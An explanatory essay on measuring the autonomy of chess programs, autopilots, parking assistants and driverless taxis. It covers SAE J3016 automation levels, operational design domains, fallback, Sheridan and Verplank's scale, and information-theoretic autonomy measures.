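# Degrees of autonomy in game-playing programs, autopilots, parking assistants and self-driving cars

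## The four kinds of system and the terms needed to judge them

Chess programs, aircraft autopilots, parking assistants and self-driving cars are machines that act without a person choosing each action. All four are narrow systems, each built for a single kind of task, such as playing chess or parking a car. They are also examples of automation, the use of a machine to do something a person would otherwise do. They differ in autonomy, the extent to which a system decides for itself what to do while running. This definition is rough, and competing ones can lead to different conclusions about the same machine, but it is enough to start from. An autopilot holding an altitude decides very little, while a driverless taxi in city traffic decides much more, though someone else still picks the destination.

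### One ordinary episode each

Someone playing chess on a laptop gives the program ten seconds a move and pushes a pawn. The program replies with a knight move. The person asked for a game at that pace, and the rules of chess determined the legal replies, typically a few dozen. The program selected one of them. Its programmers wrote all of its code but could not have predicted the knight move without running it.

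An airline pilot, level at 35,000 feet, switches on altitude hold. A minute later, rising air lifts the aircraft by 40 feet, and the autopilot lowers the nose slightly until the altimeter reads 35,000 again. The pilot chooses the altitude, and the autopilot determines how far and for how long to move the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down). The pilot must still judge whether 35,000 feet is a sensible height to fly at, because altitude hold cannot.

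Parking assistants differ in how much they leave to the driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International, describes one that parks the car while the driver stands nearby, holding down a button on the key fob. The driver chooses the space and when to park, and keeps watch, releasing the button to stop the car if a dog gets in the way. The software controls the steering and speed. A simpler assistant in the same standard only steers, and the driver works the pedals. A more capable one drives off to find a space in a designated car park, unsupervised, while its owner shops.

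In the fourth episode, a passenger in a driverless taxi has entered an address, but a double-parked van blocks the way on a two-lane street with a double yellow line. A few years ago the taxi might have stayed there. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a San Francisco rider whose taxi, run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told Bindley that two rules conflict in this situation, because a driver should neither cross the double line nor obstruct traffic. A human would go around, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

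Here the passenger asked for an address. The software determined that the van was not about to move, that passing was better than waiting, and when the gap in oncoming traffic was long enough. Well before the trip, people at Waymo had also made a decision about how the cars should drive. They had been trying, in Ludwick's words, to make the cars "confidently assertive", and they change the cars' behaviour through regular software updates. When the software cannot interpret a scene, the car can also send a question to a remote employee. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the software then takes the answer into account and continues driving the car.

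### The loop that all four run

Different as these machines are, one loop describes them all. The system senses, estimates the situation, selects an action, acts, and starts again.

The taxi's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) return raw readings, from which the software has to estimate what is around the car. A stationary van is hard to interpret because one waiting at a red light looks much like one whose driver has left to deliver a parcel. Digital Trends reported that cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that closed in 2024, used cues such as hazard lights, how long the vehicle had stood still, and whether it was a type that often double-parks, such as a delivery truck. Once it has an estimate, the software chooses whether to wait or pull out, sends commands to the steering and motor, and repeats the loop with fresh readings.

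Because the software repeats these steps, if the van drives off while the taxi is waiting for a remote employee's answer, the software detects the empty lane on its next pass and no longer needs the answer. Waymo gives this as a reason for the software to keep using its own information both before and after a reply arrives.

A chess program runs the loop once per move. The first two steps are trivial because the program has the exact location of every piece and only has to estimate which side has the better position. An autopilot's altitude hold runs the loop many times a second, using little more than the aircraft's height and rate of climb. A parking assistant has to estimate the size of a gap and the positions of the objects around it while the car moves at walking pace.

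Splitting the loop into steps also helps locate mistakes. Suppose the taxi waits ten minutes behind the van. The software may have classed the van as queueing traffic, in which case waiting was a reasonable action based on a bad estimate. Or it may have classed the van correctly, but its rules forbade crossing the line. A passenger could not tell these cases apart, but only in the second was anything wrong with action selection, the process by which a system picks its next action from those available.

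### Ways of selecting an action

The simplest method is a fixed rule. A programmer writes a condition and a response, such as "if an obstacle is closer than 30 centimetres, brake". Anyone who can read the rule can predict what the machine will do.

A feedback law replaces the single condition with a formula that turns an error into a correction. For altitude hold, let $e$ be the selected altitude minus the measured one. A basic law for the change in pitch $u$ is

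$$u = K_p\,e + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

where $K_p$ and $K_d$ are constants that an engineer has tuned. With made-up but convenient values, say $K_p$ = 0.01 degrees per foot and $K_d$ = 0.02 degrees per foot per second, an aircraft that is 40 feet too high and neither climbing nor sinking gets a command of −0.4 degrees, slightly nose down. Once it is sinking back at 5 feet per second, and is still 30 feet high, the first term gives −0.3 and the second +0.1, so the command eases to −0.2. The second term is there to stop the aircraft from overshooting. Nothing in the formula compares alternatives. It has one output for each input.

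Search does compare alternatives. The program predicts where each available action would lead, scores the predicted results and takes the action with the best score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a V(f(s,a))$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $f$ predicts the result of action $a$, and $V$ is the score. In chess the prediction has to allow for the opponent's best reply, the program's answer to that reply, and so on, so the program looks many moves ahead. The programmers therefore could not name the knight move, since they had specified how to compare futures but left the comparison itself to the program.

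The remaining method is a learned function. Programmers choose its general form, and training, either on examples or by trial and error, sets the numbers inside it, of which there may be millions. The function may choose an action directly from the situation, or it may do one part of the job, such as computing the score $V$ used in a search.

Real systems mostly mix these methods. *Automated Driving*, a set of lecture slides (Stolz, 2020), divides the software of a self-driving car into a stack. At the top, a search over a street map finds the route. Below that, a behaviour planner picks reactions that obey the traffic rules and still make progress along the route. Further down, other parts of the software plan an exact trajectory, and a feedback law usually keeps the car on it. Because these parts often decide in different ways, a person judging the car has to ask about each one.

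People set the objective for each of the four systems in the episodes above, whatever method the system uses to select actions. The objective is the quantity or condition those actions are meant to achieve. It may be explicit, such as winning at chess or holding 35,000 feet, or it may be a weighted penalty for delay and for closeness to other vehicles. If the system follows a fixed rule, the objective may exist only in the mind of the person who wrote the rule.

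### Strategic, tactical and operational layers

The choices in a large task vary greatly in size, and it helps to sort them before asking who makes them. SAE International divides driving into three levels, following a 1985 proposal by the driver-behaviour researcher J. A. Michon. Strategic choices are about whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. Tactical choices are about manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes or picking a speed. Operational work is making split-second corrections to steering, brake and accelerator to keep the car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

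Choosing to take the taxi to that address at that hour is a strategic decision. Passing the van instead of waiting behind it is tactical, and keeping a steady gap between the taxi's mirror and the van's is operational.

Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, argues that the strategic layer always belongs to the user, who either makes the choices directly or sets the goals for software that makes them. He is answering an old quip that a truly autonomous car, told to drive to work, would head for the beach. On his account no car will do that, however advanced, because autonomy in driving covers only the two lower layers, the tactical and the operational. That seems right about destinations, but it fits routes less well. A taxi passenger does not normally choose the streets, and SAE International accepts that in a fleet of driverless taxis software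 may handle timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, within purposes that the dispatcher has set. SAE still classes all of these choices as strategic, so anyone who counts only tactical and operational choices will miss some that a machine made.

The layers can be applied to the other systems with some care. Altitude hold is purely operational, and the pilot handles the layers above. A chess program has almost no operational layer, since moving a piece on a screen takes no skill. Chess players use "strategy" and "tactics" for two kinds of thinking about moves, but these are unrelated to the layers here.

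### The driving task, its limits and what happens at them

Four terms from the driving standard are the main ones used to judge cars. The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of driving, which comprises the tactical and operational layers. SAE International lists its parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination. The list helps identify which parts a system leaves to the driver. A car that parks itself while its driver holds the key-fob button does all of the steering and speed control, but it does not perform the whole task because the driver must still watch for obstacles such as a dog.

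The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including roads, speeds, weather, time of day and area. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle for use only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so at dusk that vehicle is outside its domain even in the middle of the base. Waymo filed a public statement and map of its domain with California's utilities regulator, after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved that domain on November 21, 2025. A manufacturer may base a domain's limits on revenue or risk as well as on what the technology can do.

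*Fallback* is the response, by a person or the system itself, when the system fails or leaves its domain. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a system driving in a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers around the wreck. In the other, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help, with no person involved. A system can be fully capable of driving and still depend on a human for fallback.

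The parked vehicle in the second case has reached a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue the trip. Some risk can remain, because the vehicle may have to stop in its own lane, depending on the fault and the road. A taxi waiting behind a double-parked van is not in this condition, because it has not failed or left its domain and still counts as driving.

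These terms fit systems other than road vehicles less well. An autopilot's fallback is to disconnect with a warning and leave the pilot flying, but an aircraft at 35,000 feet cannot safely stop, so the pilot's readiness to take over matters much more than a driver's. If a chess program crashes, it loses the game on time and nobody is hurt.

### Autonomy, competence, safety and complexity

A household thermostat shows why these four properties should be kept separate, though people often treat them as one. It can run for years without help, but it decides almost nothing. It measures only the temperature, compares it with a number someone has set, and turns the heating on or off. Needing no help is therefore a poor measure of autonomy when a system has little to decide. Conventional cruise control is similar. It holds a speed without taking account of the car in front, and SAE International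 classes it as no driving automation.

Competence is how well a system does its task. A chess program that picks legal moves at random decides every move itself but loses to a beginner. A strong program is just as competent when it advises a human player as when it plays alone, but the human makes the final choice of move.

Safety concerns how much harm a system does and how often, and it depends heavily on the surroundings. Chess programs are safe because their moves have no physical effects. Much of the key-fob parking assistant's safety comes from its low speed and the person holding the button. SAE International's levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, describe how the work is divided between human and system, and SAE warns against treating them as ratings of quality. A feature that doesn't meet the definition of a level is not necessarily unsafe, and Level 4 is not "better" than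 Level 3.

The complexity of the task or the machinery is also distinct from the level of autonomy. For decades, airport shuttles have done all of their own driving and fallback on closed tracks, where barriers keep everything else out. A system that drives on open roads in bad weather but relies on a human for fallback has a lower level, even though its job is far harder.

### The order of judgement

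Judging how autonomous one of these systems is takes up to five steps. The first is to define what counts as an autonomous decision, because the other steps depend on it. The second is to assign a level, which for a car describes who is supposed to do what. The level does not describe the mechanism, so the third step is to trace how the system chooses its moves, control inputs, paths or manoeuvres. The fourth is to measure how much human help remains, since a car with an empty driver's seat may still depend on people elsewhere. If the design relies on a human supervisor, the fifth step is to test whether that person could take over in the time available.

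## Deciding what counts as an autonomous decision

A good test for a definition of autonomy is to compare a thermostat set to 20 degrees with a chess program that answers a pawn move with a knight move. Both work without help, but most people would say that the chess program decides something and that the thermostat doesn't, or barely does. A useful definition should either explain that difference or give a reason to reject the distinction.

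### Five criteria

The most common criterion is that no person intervenes. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) surveys earlier definitions and finds mostly small variations on the ability to operate and make decisions without people. Some definitions rule out continuous human involvement, some rule out direct involvement, and some rule out any human input. If any input disqualifies a machine, the thermostat and the chess program both fail, because a person set the thermostat to 20 degrees and asked the program for a game. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) requires only that no person intervene directly in real time, so both machines pass, as does a wind-up clock. The criterion is easy to check, but a machine can meet it without having anything to decide.

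*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of “autonomy”. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much more of one than of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers were capable of more than NASA allowed them to do. Because a failure would have cost so much, a large team of engineers micromanaged them. It is usually more dangerous to give a machine freedom to act in situations beyond its abilities than to restrict a capable one.

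Bradshaw and colleagues consider a thermostat largely self-sufficient and self-directed, provided it doesn't have to work outdoors in Antarctica. They argue that almost any machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A chess program that only advises a player is less self-directed than one that plays, but just as self-sufficient. On this account, the two programs differ mainly in the size of their tasks.

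Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines autonomy differently, by how much a system relies on what it has perceived and learned for itself instead of on its designer's prior knowledge. The thermostat has none, because its whole rule came from the factory. A chess program relies on its programmers' knowledge if they wrote in the value of a queen, and much more on its own experience if it worked out that value from millions of practice games. Yet both versions could be equally strong and could pick moves by comparing the same possible futures, so where a program's knowledge came from is a separate question from who chooses its moves.

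*Autonomy*, a guide from the University of Queensland's law school, treats autonomy as a relation: a system is autonomous only from someone and for some function. An aircraft whose autopilot holds course and altitude has autonomy in flight, but not in navigation or refuelling. A thermostat is autonomous from the householder in switching the boiler, but the householder chooses the temperature. A chess program is autonomous from its user in choosing moves, but the user decides whether it plays.

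The guide also grades the relation in two ways, by how often a person has to step in and by how high-level that person's instructions are. An aircraft is more autonomous if its pilot can simply ask for a flight from Melbourne to Brisbane than if the pilot must enter coordinates, altitudes and airspeeds. The two measures can give different results. A householder may adjust a thermostat only twice a year, but has to set an exact temperature. Someone playing a chess program has to start every game, but only needs to tell it "play me".

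The most demanding criterion is strong self-governance. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler distinguishes two kinds of autonomous machine. A strongly autonomous machine would generate its own goals, arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. A mildly autonomous machine is one to which people cede significant control within its domain, and Wheeler's examples include self-driving cars. A thermostat and a chess program both fail the strong test because neither can adopt a goal that nobody gave it. The chess program passes the mild test whenever someone lets it play, while the thermostat passes only if controlling a boiler counts as significant.

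Autopilots, parking assistants and self-driving cars also fail the strong test, because people set their objectives, so the test cannot help to rank any of these machines. The relational criterion is more useful because whoever applies it has to name a function and a person, but to exclude the wind-up clock it must also require that more than one action is open when the system starts. A workable definition is that a decision is autonomous, for a given function, to the extent that the system's own process picks among several open actions and no person has fixed the answer for that case or has to confirm it. The chess program meets this definition at nearly every move, while the thermostat barely meets it because its maker fixed the answer for every temperature.

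### SAE's objection to the word

Engineers who write standards prefer to avoid the word "autonomous". One aim of SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the dynamic driving task, is to avoid ambiguous terms or define them. SAE's magazine *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2022) reported that J3016 has deprecated "autonomous" since its first edition.

SAE objects to the word "autonomous" for three reasons. First, robotics and AI researchers had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people then stretched it to cover everything such a system does, until it meant no more than "automated". Second, it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication or cooperation for important functions, such as collecting data. Third, it suggests self-government, but SAE says, in a passage quoted by Fernández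 Llorca, that even the most advanced driving systems "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users".

Fernández Llorca defends the word "autonomous" against the last two complaints. On this view, a car that learns the colour of a traffic light by radio is as autonomous as one that reads it with a camera, because a wireless message is just another input. The complaint about self-government would also apply to SAE's preferred vocabulary, because the dictionary senses of "automatic" include "self-acting". The argument about radio works for a traffic light, but it works less well when the message comes from a person who has looked at the scene and recommended a way through, because that message contains part of the decision. SAE is right that "autonomous vehicle" hides this kind of help, which a description can show by naming the function and the person.

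### A measure in bits

In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) propose a numerical measure of autonomy, which they call tentative. They consider a system and its environment and ask how well an observer could predict the system's next state.

Their unit is the bit, and the quantity underneath is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable $X$ takes its possible values with probabilities $p_i$, its entropy is

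$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014, *The Information Theory of Individuality*). The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the observer has learned $Y$.

The measure combines two requirements. The environment must not fix the system's next state, a condition called non-heteronomy, from the Greek for rule by another. The system's own present state must fix it, which is self-determination. Write $S_n$ for the system's state at step $n$ and $E_n$ for the environment's. In the form that Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, gives, with a small change of index, the score is

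$$A_m = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_n, \dots, E_{n-m}) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_n, \dots, E_{n-m})$$

where $m$ sets how far back the observer's record of the environment goes. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen the environment. The second is what still remains after the observer has seen the system's own state as well. Their difference is the part that the system's own state explains.

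Three devices, each with a light that is either on or off, show how this works. At every step, each device receives the result of a fair coin toss as its input. The copier sets its light to match the toss. The random device ignores the toss and sets its light by a fair toss of its own. The blinker also ignores the toss and alternates between on and off, and the observer doesn't know which it started with.

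| Device | Bits left after seeing the input | Bits left after also seeing its own state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random device | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blinker | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copier scores 0 because its input completely determines its state. The random device doesn't depend on its input, but it also scores 0 because its present state doesn't help predict the next one. The blinker scores 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit device. This score assumes that the observer doesn't know the starting state. An observer who knew that the light started on could predict every later state by counting steps, and the score would drop to 0.

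Oddly, a blinking light gets the highest score, because the measure rewards independence and internal order, and neither requires the device to do anything well. The mismatch between score and ability is even greater in chess. If a program clears its memory before each move and always examines the same positions in the same order, the board completely determines its reply. If the observer treats the board as the environment and the reply as the program's next state, the program scores 0, the same as the copier, even if it could beat a world champion. Nobody could work out the reply without doing the search, but entropy doesn't measure how hard a prediction is to compute.

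A thermostat can score higher than that if it has a gap between its two switching points. Many real ones turn the heating on below, say, 19 degrees and off above 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off. Between 19 and 21, the heating stays as it was. If the room is in that band half the time, and the heating is then equally likely to be on or off, the present temperature leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty, which the thermostat's own state removes. With $m = 0$, the score is 0.5. But the half bit only reflects past temperatures, so an observer with a long enough temperature record could work out the heating's state by checking whether the room was last below 19 or above 21.

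Albantakis ran into the same problem with 150 small artificial agents, evolved in a simulation to follow a path marked with turn symbols. Agents that needed memory for their version of the task scored about 1 bit, given four steps of history, and those that could do without it scored about 0. Albantakis points out that the extra bit probably came from the environment originally and might vanish with a longer history. With a long enough history, the measure might capture only random noise inside the agent. But discounting memory altogether seems wrong, since memory frees a system from reacting only to the present moment.

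Another problem arises when a system and its environment influence each other. The thermostat responds to the room's temperature and also changes it, so an observer who sees the two change together cannot tell which caused the other to change. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the score above for a system that cannot affect its environment. For a system that fully controls its environment, they leave the environment out of the formula and measure only how much the system's present state reveals about its next one. If the observer knows how the parts interact, a causal version of the measure can resolve the ambiguity.

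An autonomy score can measure how much a system's current state helps predict its next state once the environment is known, but this fails when system and environment act jointly. Consider a lamp with a button that switches it on or off, and a person who tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to press it. Knowing only the coin toss leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp's next state, and knowing the lamp's current state too leaves none. The lamp therefore scores 1 bit, although the person caused every change. If the observer drops the environment from the formula, the lamp scores 0. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by splitting the score into information that the system's state gives alone and information that it gives only in combination with the environment.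 Researchers have not settled on one way to calculate the split.

Ingel and colleagues applied the measure to programs that learn by trial and error, including one that collects food on a five-by-five grid. They wanted a measure other than the reward score because two programs can earn the same reward while relying to different degrees on their immediate surroundings. The measure does not reflect competence, which is not a defect for this purpose but would make it very misleading as a ranking of how capable machines are.

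### Judging from behaviour alone

The information measure requires access to a system's internal states, which a bystander does not have. Pittman therefore proposes to estimate autonomy from visible actions. An observer records what the machine does, such as a left turn at a certain speed and angle, and compares the sequence with a lookup table of human behaviour using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The resulting score corresponds to one of SAE's levels of driving automation. For example, 0.0 to 1.9 is Level 1 and 5.0 to 5.9 is Level 5. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because an observer cannot tell what else the machine might be able to do.

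The proposal is an untested sketch, and its scale seems to run in an odd direction. A car that exactly matched the table's description of human driving would have an edit distance of 0 and be placed at Level 1, while a car that wandered about would score higher. SAE's levels also depend on who is supposed to supervise and who handles a failure, and a car's path through a junction doesn't show either.

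In Albantakis's results, the causal version of the autonomy measure varied considerably among agents evolved for the same task, because it depends on each agent's internal mechanism. This suggests that two systems could behave identically and still differ in autonomy. For example, one chess program might look up a reply in a stored list of openings while another finds the same reply by search, and an observer who saw only the move could not tell them apart.

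### Whether a programmed machine decides anything

Some people would reject any attempt to identify autonomous decisions by machines. They would argue that a program's output follows from its code, which programmers wrote, and its inputs, which come from the world, so the machine decides nothing.

A choice can follow from someone's instructions without that person having already made it. A traveller who tells a booking program to buy the cheapest ticket has decided how to choose, but hasn't chosen an airline and may be surprised by the result. The chess programmers are in the same position because they left the comparison of moves to the program.

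Making a machine less predictable would not enable it to make real decisions either, so determinism is not the obstacle. A thermostat that randomly broke its rule one time in ten would only control the temperature less well. The random device in the table fails for the same reason. Randomness can still be useful to a system that decides when to use it. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that an agent may sensibly leave a choice to chance to save time or to keep an opponent guessing.

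Dennett also argues more generally that being in control of something, including oneself, does not require controlling every cause that acts on it. In Wheeler's example, a footballer taking a free kick controls the shot by allowing for the wind, which the player cannot control. If prior causes rule out decisions, and human brains turn out to work deterministically, then people decide nothing either. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but "decision" would then no longer distinguish a driver from a brick, and people would need another word for what the driver does.

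Part of the argument is sound. It is nearly right about the thermostat, whose maker could write out every response in two lines, and about a chess program that is still playing from its stored openings. It also rightly holds people responsible for using the method of selection they chose, even when they could not foresee what it would select. Wheeler doubts that a self-driving car is the kind of thing anyone could blame.

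### Whether learning makes a machine autonomous

The opposite mistake is to treat learning as enough for autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues cite a distinction along these lines from Shrestha, in which autonomous AI makes its own decisions and learns from its environment, while automated AI is a product of design or coding. This view is partly right. According to Wheeler, the philosopher Margaret Boden counts learning as one aspect of autonomy because two initially identical machines can come to respond differently to the same situation after different experiences. The designer's plan then no longer explains the difference between them.

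Learning and deciding can occur separately. A thermostat may learn when a household gets up and start the heating earlier, but it still only switches a boiler to reach a temperature that a person chose. A photo program may learn to recognise thousands of faces and take no action at all. A chess program with entirely hand-written scoring learns nothing but still picks its own moves.

It also matters when a program learns, because developers can train it and then freeze it before release, so that it learns nothing while it runs. A thousand cars with the same frozen software lack the individuality Boden had in mind. Boden's account has two further aspects: how far the machine's mechanisms organised themselves rather than being designed from outside, and how far the machine can reflect on them and change them. A system that scores well on learning could still score very poorly on both.

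Learning does change how well people can anticipate a machine's choices. Wheeler describes a network that had learned to sort pictures into cars and non-cars. When researchers altered a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, the network classified pictures of cars as non-cars. No programmer had written a rule that produced this error. A learned system may therefore depart from its designers' intentions in ways they could not have listed. This is a good reason to test it carefully, but it does not mean that the system has adopted goals of its own.

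### Five questions for judging a system

These arguments leave five questions to ask about any machine. They are best asked about one function at a time, since the answers for steering and for choosing a destination can be very different in the same system.

1. **Who set the objective?** The householder chose 20 degrees, and the programmers built in winning at chess. In a more complicated system, people may have set the objective indirectly, for example by choosing how heavily to penalise delay.

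2. **Which actions are open while it runs?** The thermostat has two and the chess program typically has a few dozen. Count only what the system may actually do. If its rules forbid everything except waiting, it has no choice to make, however sophisticated the software.

3. **What picks among them?** It may be a rule whose results someone could have listed in advance, a formula, a search, a learned function or plain chance. If a person wrote the answer for this very case, the choice was that person's.

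4. **Who can veto the choice, and how fast?** A veto matters only if someone can see the choice coming and has time to stop it. A householder who dislikes the heat has hours to turn it down. A driver parking a car with a key-fob button can stop it by letting go, though only after noticing the dog. A player facing a chess program has no veto, while a player taking its advice can reject any move before the clock runs out.

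5. **What does it do at the edge of its conditions?** A thermostat with a faulty sensor goes on applying its rule to the wrong temperature. A chess program hardly has an edge, because the rules of the game cover every position that it can reach. An autopilot that disconnects hands the next decision to the pilot, whereas a driverless car that pulls over has to choose where to stop.

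## Assigning a level of automation

It can take a page of notes for each function to work out who set a system's objective, who can veto its choices and what happens when it reaches its limits. Engineers, regulators and car buyers usually want something shorter, so several groups have built scales that reduce the answer to a number. The meaning of that number depends heavily on what the scale counts.

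### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known early scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying underwater robots whose operators sit in a ship, where the delay in the signals makes it hard to steer every movement by hand. Their scale has ten ways of splitting a decision between a person and a computer. Slightly shortened, the version that later researchers mostly use is:

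1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
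9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Rating a machine means picking one decision and finding the line that fits. A chess program that lists every legal move is at level 2 for the choice of move. If it lists only the best three, it is at level 3, and if it recommends one, it is at level 4. If it also has a button that plays the recommended move, it is at level 5. A program that plays as an opponent is at level 7, because it moves without anyone's approval and the move always appears on the board afterwards. It can't go any higher, because the other player has to see the move to answer it.

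A thermostat is at level 8 because it switches the boiler on without approval and the householder has to check to find out. It therefore ranks above the chess program, although it decides almost nothing. The problem is that levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person learns afterwards, and from level 5 upwards the scale does not measure how many actions the machine had to choose from.

### Rating four functions separately

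Sheridan returned to the problem in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, gives a machine four ratings instead of one: for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The ten levels serve as the scale for deciding, and the other functions run from low to high. Neither of the machines below has an official rating, but the scheme gives roughly this:

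| Function | Chess program playing a game | Autopilot holding 35,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it receives the exact position | High for height and rate of climb, none for weather or other aircraft |
| Analysing it | High: it looks many moves ahead and scores the results | Low: it compares two heights and tracks how fast the gap is changing |
| Deciding | 7 for the choice of move | 8 for moving the elevator, 1 for choosing the altitude |
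| Acting | High: it moves the piece on the screen | High: it moves the elevator |

The autopilot gets two ratings for deciding because holding an altitude involves two decisions, one of which the pilot makes. If the chess program only advises a player, its first two ratings stay the same, but its rating for deciding drops to 4 and its rating for acting drops to the bottom of the scale.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the scheme to help designers decide how much of each function to automate. A designer tries a combination of levels and considers how it affects the operator's workload, awareness and skills, then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Four ratings suit that purpose better than one, but they still give little indication of the size of the choice, so the elevator's rating of 8 is as misleading as the thermostat's.

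### The SAE questions in order

The usual scale for cars is SAE International's J3016, which bases its six levels on five criteria. Whoever assigns a level to a single driving feature asks the criteria as questions, in order, and stops at the first "no".

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is at Level 0. Automatic emergency braking stops here, because it steps in only for a moment.
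2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching for objects and events, and respond to them? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also handle the fallback, without counting on a person? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work in all the road conditions that a human driver could manage? If not, it is at Level 4. If so, it is at Level 5.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance because a human driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 and above, the feature is an automated driving system, which performs the whole dynamic driving task while engaged.

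The fourth question needs the most care. SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request, which tells a human to resume control. The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road, but must respond to the request, and to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre even without one. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves if the road has a clear shoulder. That doesn't make them Level 4, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs one. A Level 4 car may still ask a passenger to drive as it nears the edge of its domain, but if the passenger is asleep, it must reach that condition without help.

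### Five systems classified

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. It controls speed but doesn't steer, so it fails the second question and is at Level 1. Parking assistance that only steers is also at Level 1, because the driver works the pedals. In slides from 2017, SAE International applied the level to all the functions that a driver can engage at the same time, so adaptive cruise control and lane centring, each at Level 1 alone, are at Level 2 together.

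Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is at Level 2. It steers, controls speed, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in cities as well as on motorways, and it detects and responds to traffic lights and pedestrians. It does not pass the third question, because Tesla requires the driver to watch the road and correct whatever the software misses, which leaves part of the watching to a person.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot performs the whole driving task on certain motorways, and the driver may look away until it prompts them to take over. It fails the fourth question, so it is at Level 3. Its domain is narrow. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters tested it themselves and report in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) that it needed another vehicle to follow, and that it prompted the driver to take over before roadworks and whenever it detected a wet road, cold or glare.

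A Waymo taxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and must handle its own fallback, so it passes the fourth question. It fails the fifth because it works only in certain areas, which puts it at Level 4. Remote employees respond to the software's requests for guidance but don't drive the car, so their involvement doesn't change the level.

These classifications follow the April 2021 edition. No later edition seems to have appeared by December 2026, although the equivalent text that SAE International publishes with the standards body ISO is marked for revision in its catalogue entry.

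### What a level leaves out

The maker decides a feature's level by deciding whether a driver is expected to be watching, so nobody can find the level just by driving the car. SAE warns that the information needed to answer the questions "cannot be empirically derived". A tester on a track can measure how well a car keeps its lane, but not what the maker expects of the driver. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes the 2018 edition of the standard: "Levels are assigned, rather than measured". Adaptive cruise control stays at Level 1 even if the person using it falls asleep, and that person is still the driver.

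U.S. federal guidance from 2016 likewise made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own systems, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, would review the result and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed.

A level also applies to a feature, although advertisements often apply it to a whole car. One of SAE's examples is a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, both Level 1, and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. Its owner drives it to the motorway by hand, at Level 0. The label "a Level 3 car" is accurate only for the part of the trip spent in the jam.

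The level depends on the role the maker gives to people, so similar software can have very different levels. For example, a company might install the same driving software in two cars. It tells the owner of the first car to watch the road at all times, so that feature is at Level 2. The second car has no driver, and the company has added whatever backup brakes, sensors and code the car needs to stop safely on its own. That feature is at Level 4, though the two cars might drive the same way in ordinary traffic.

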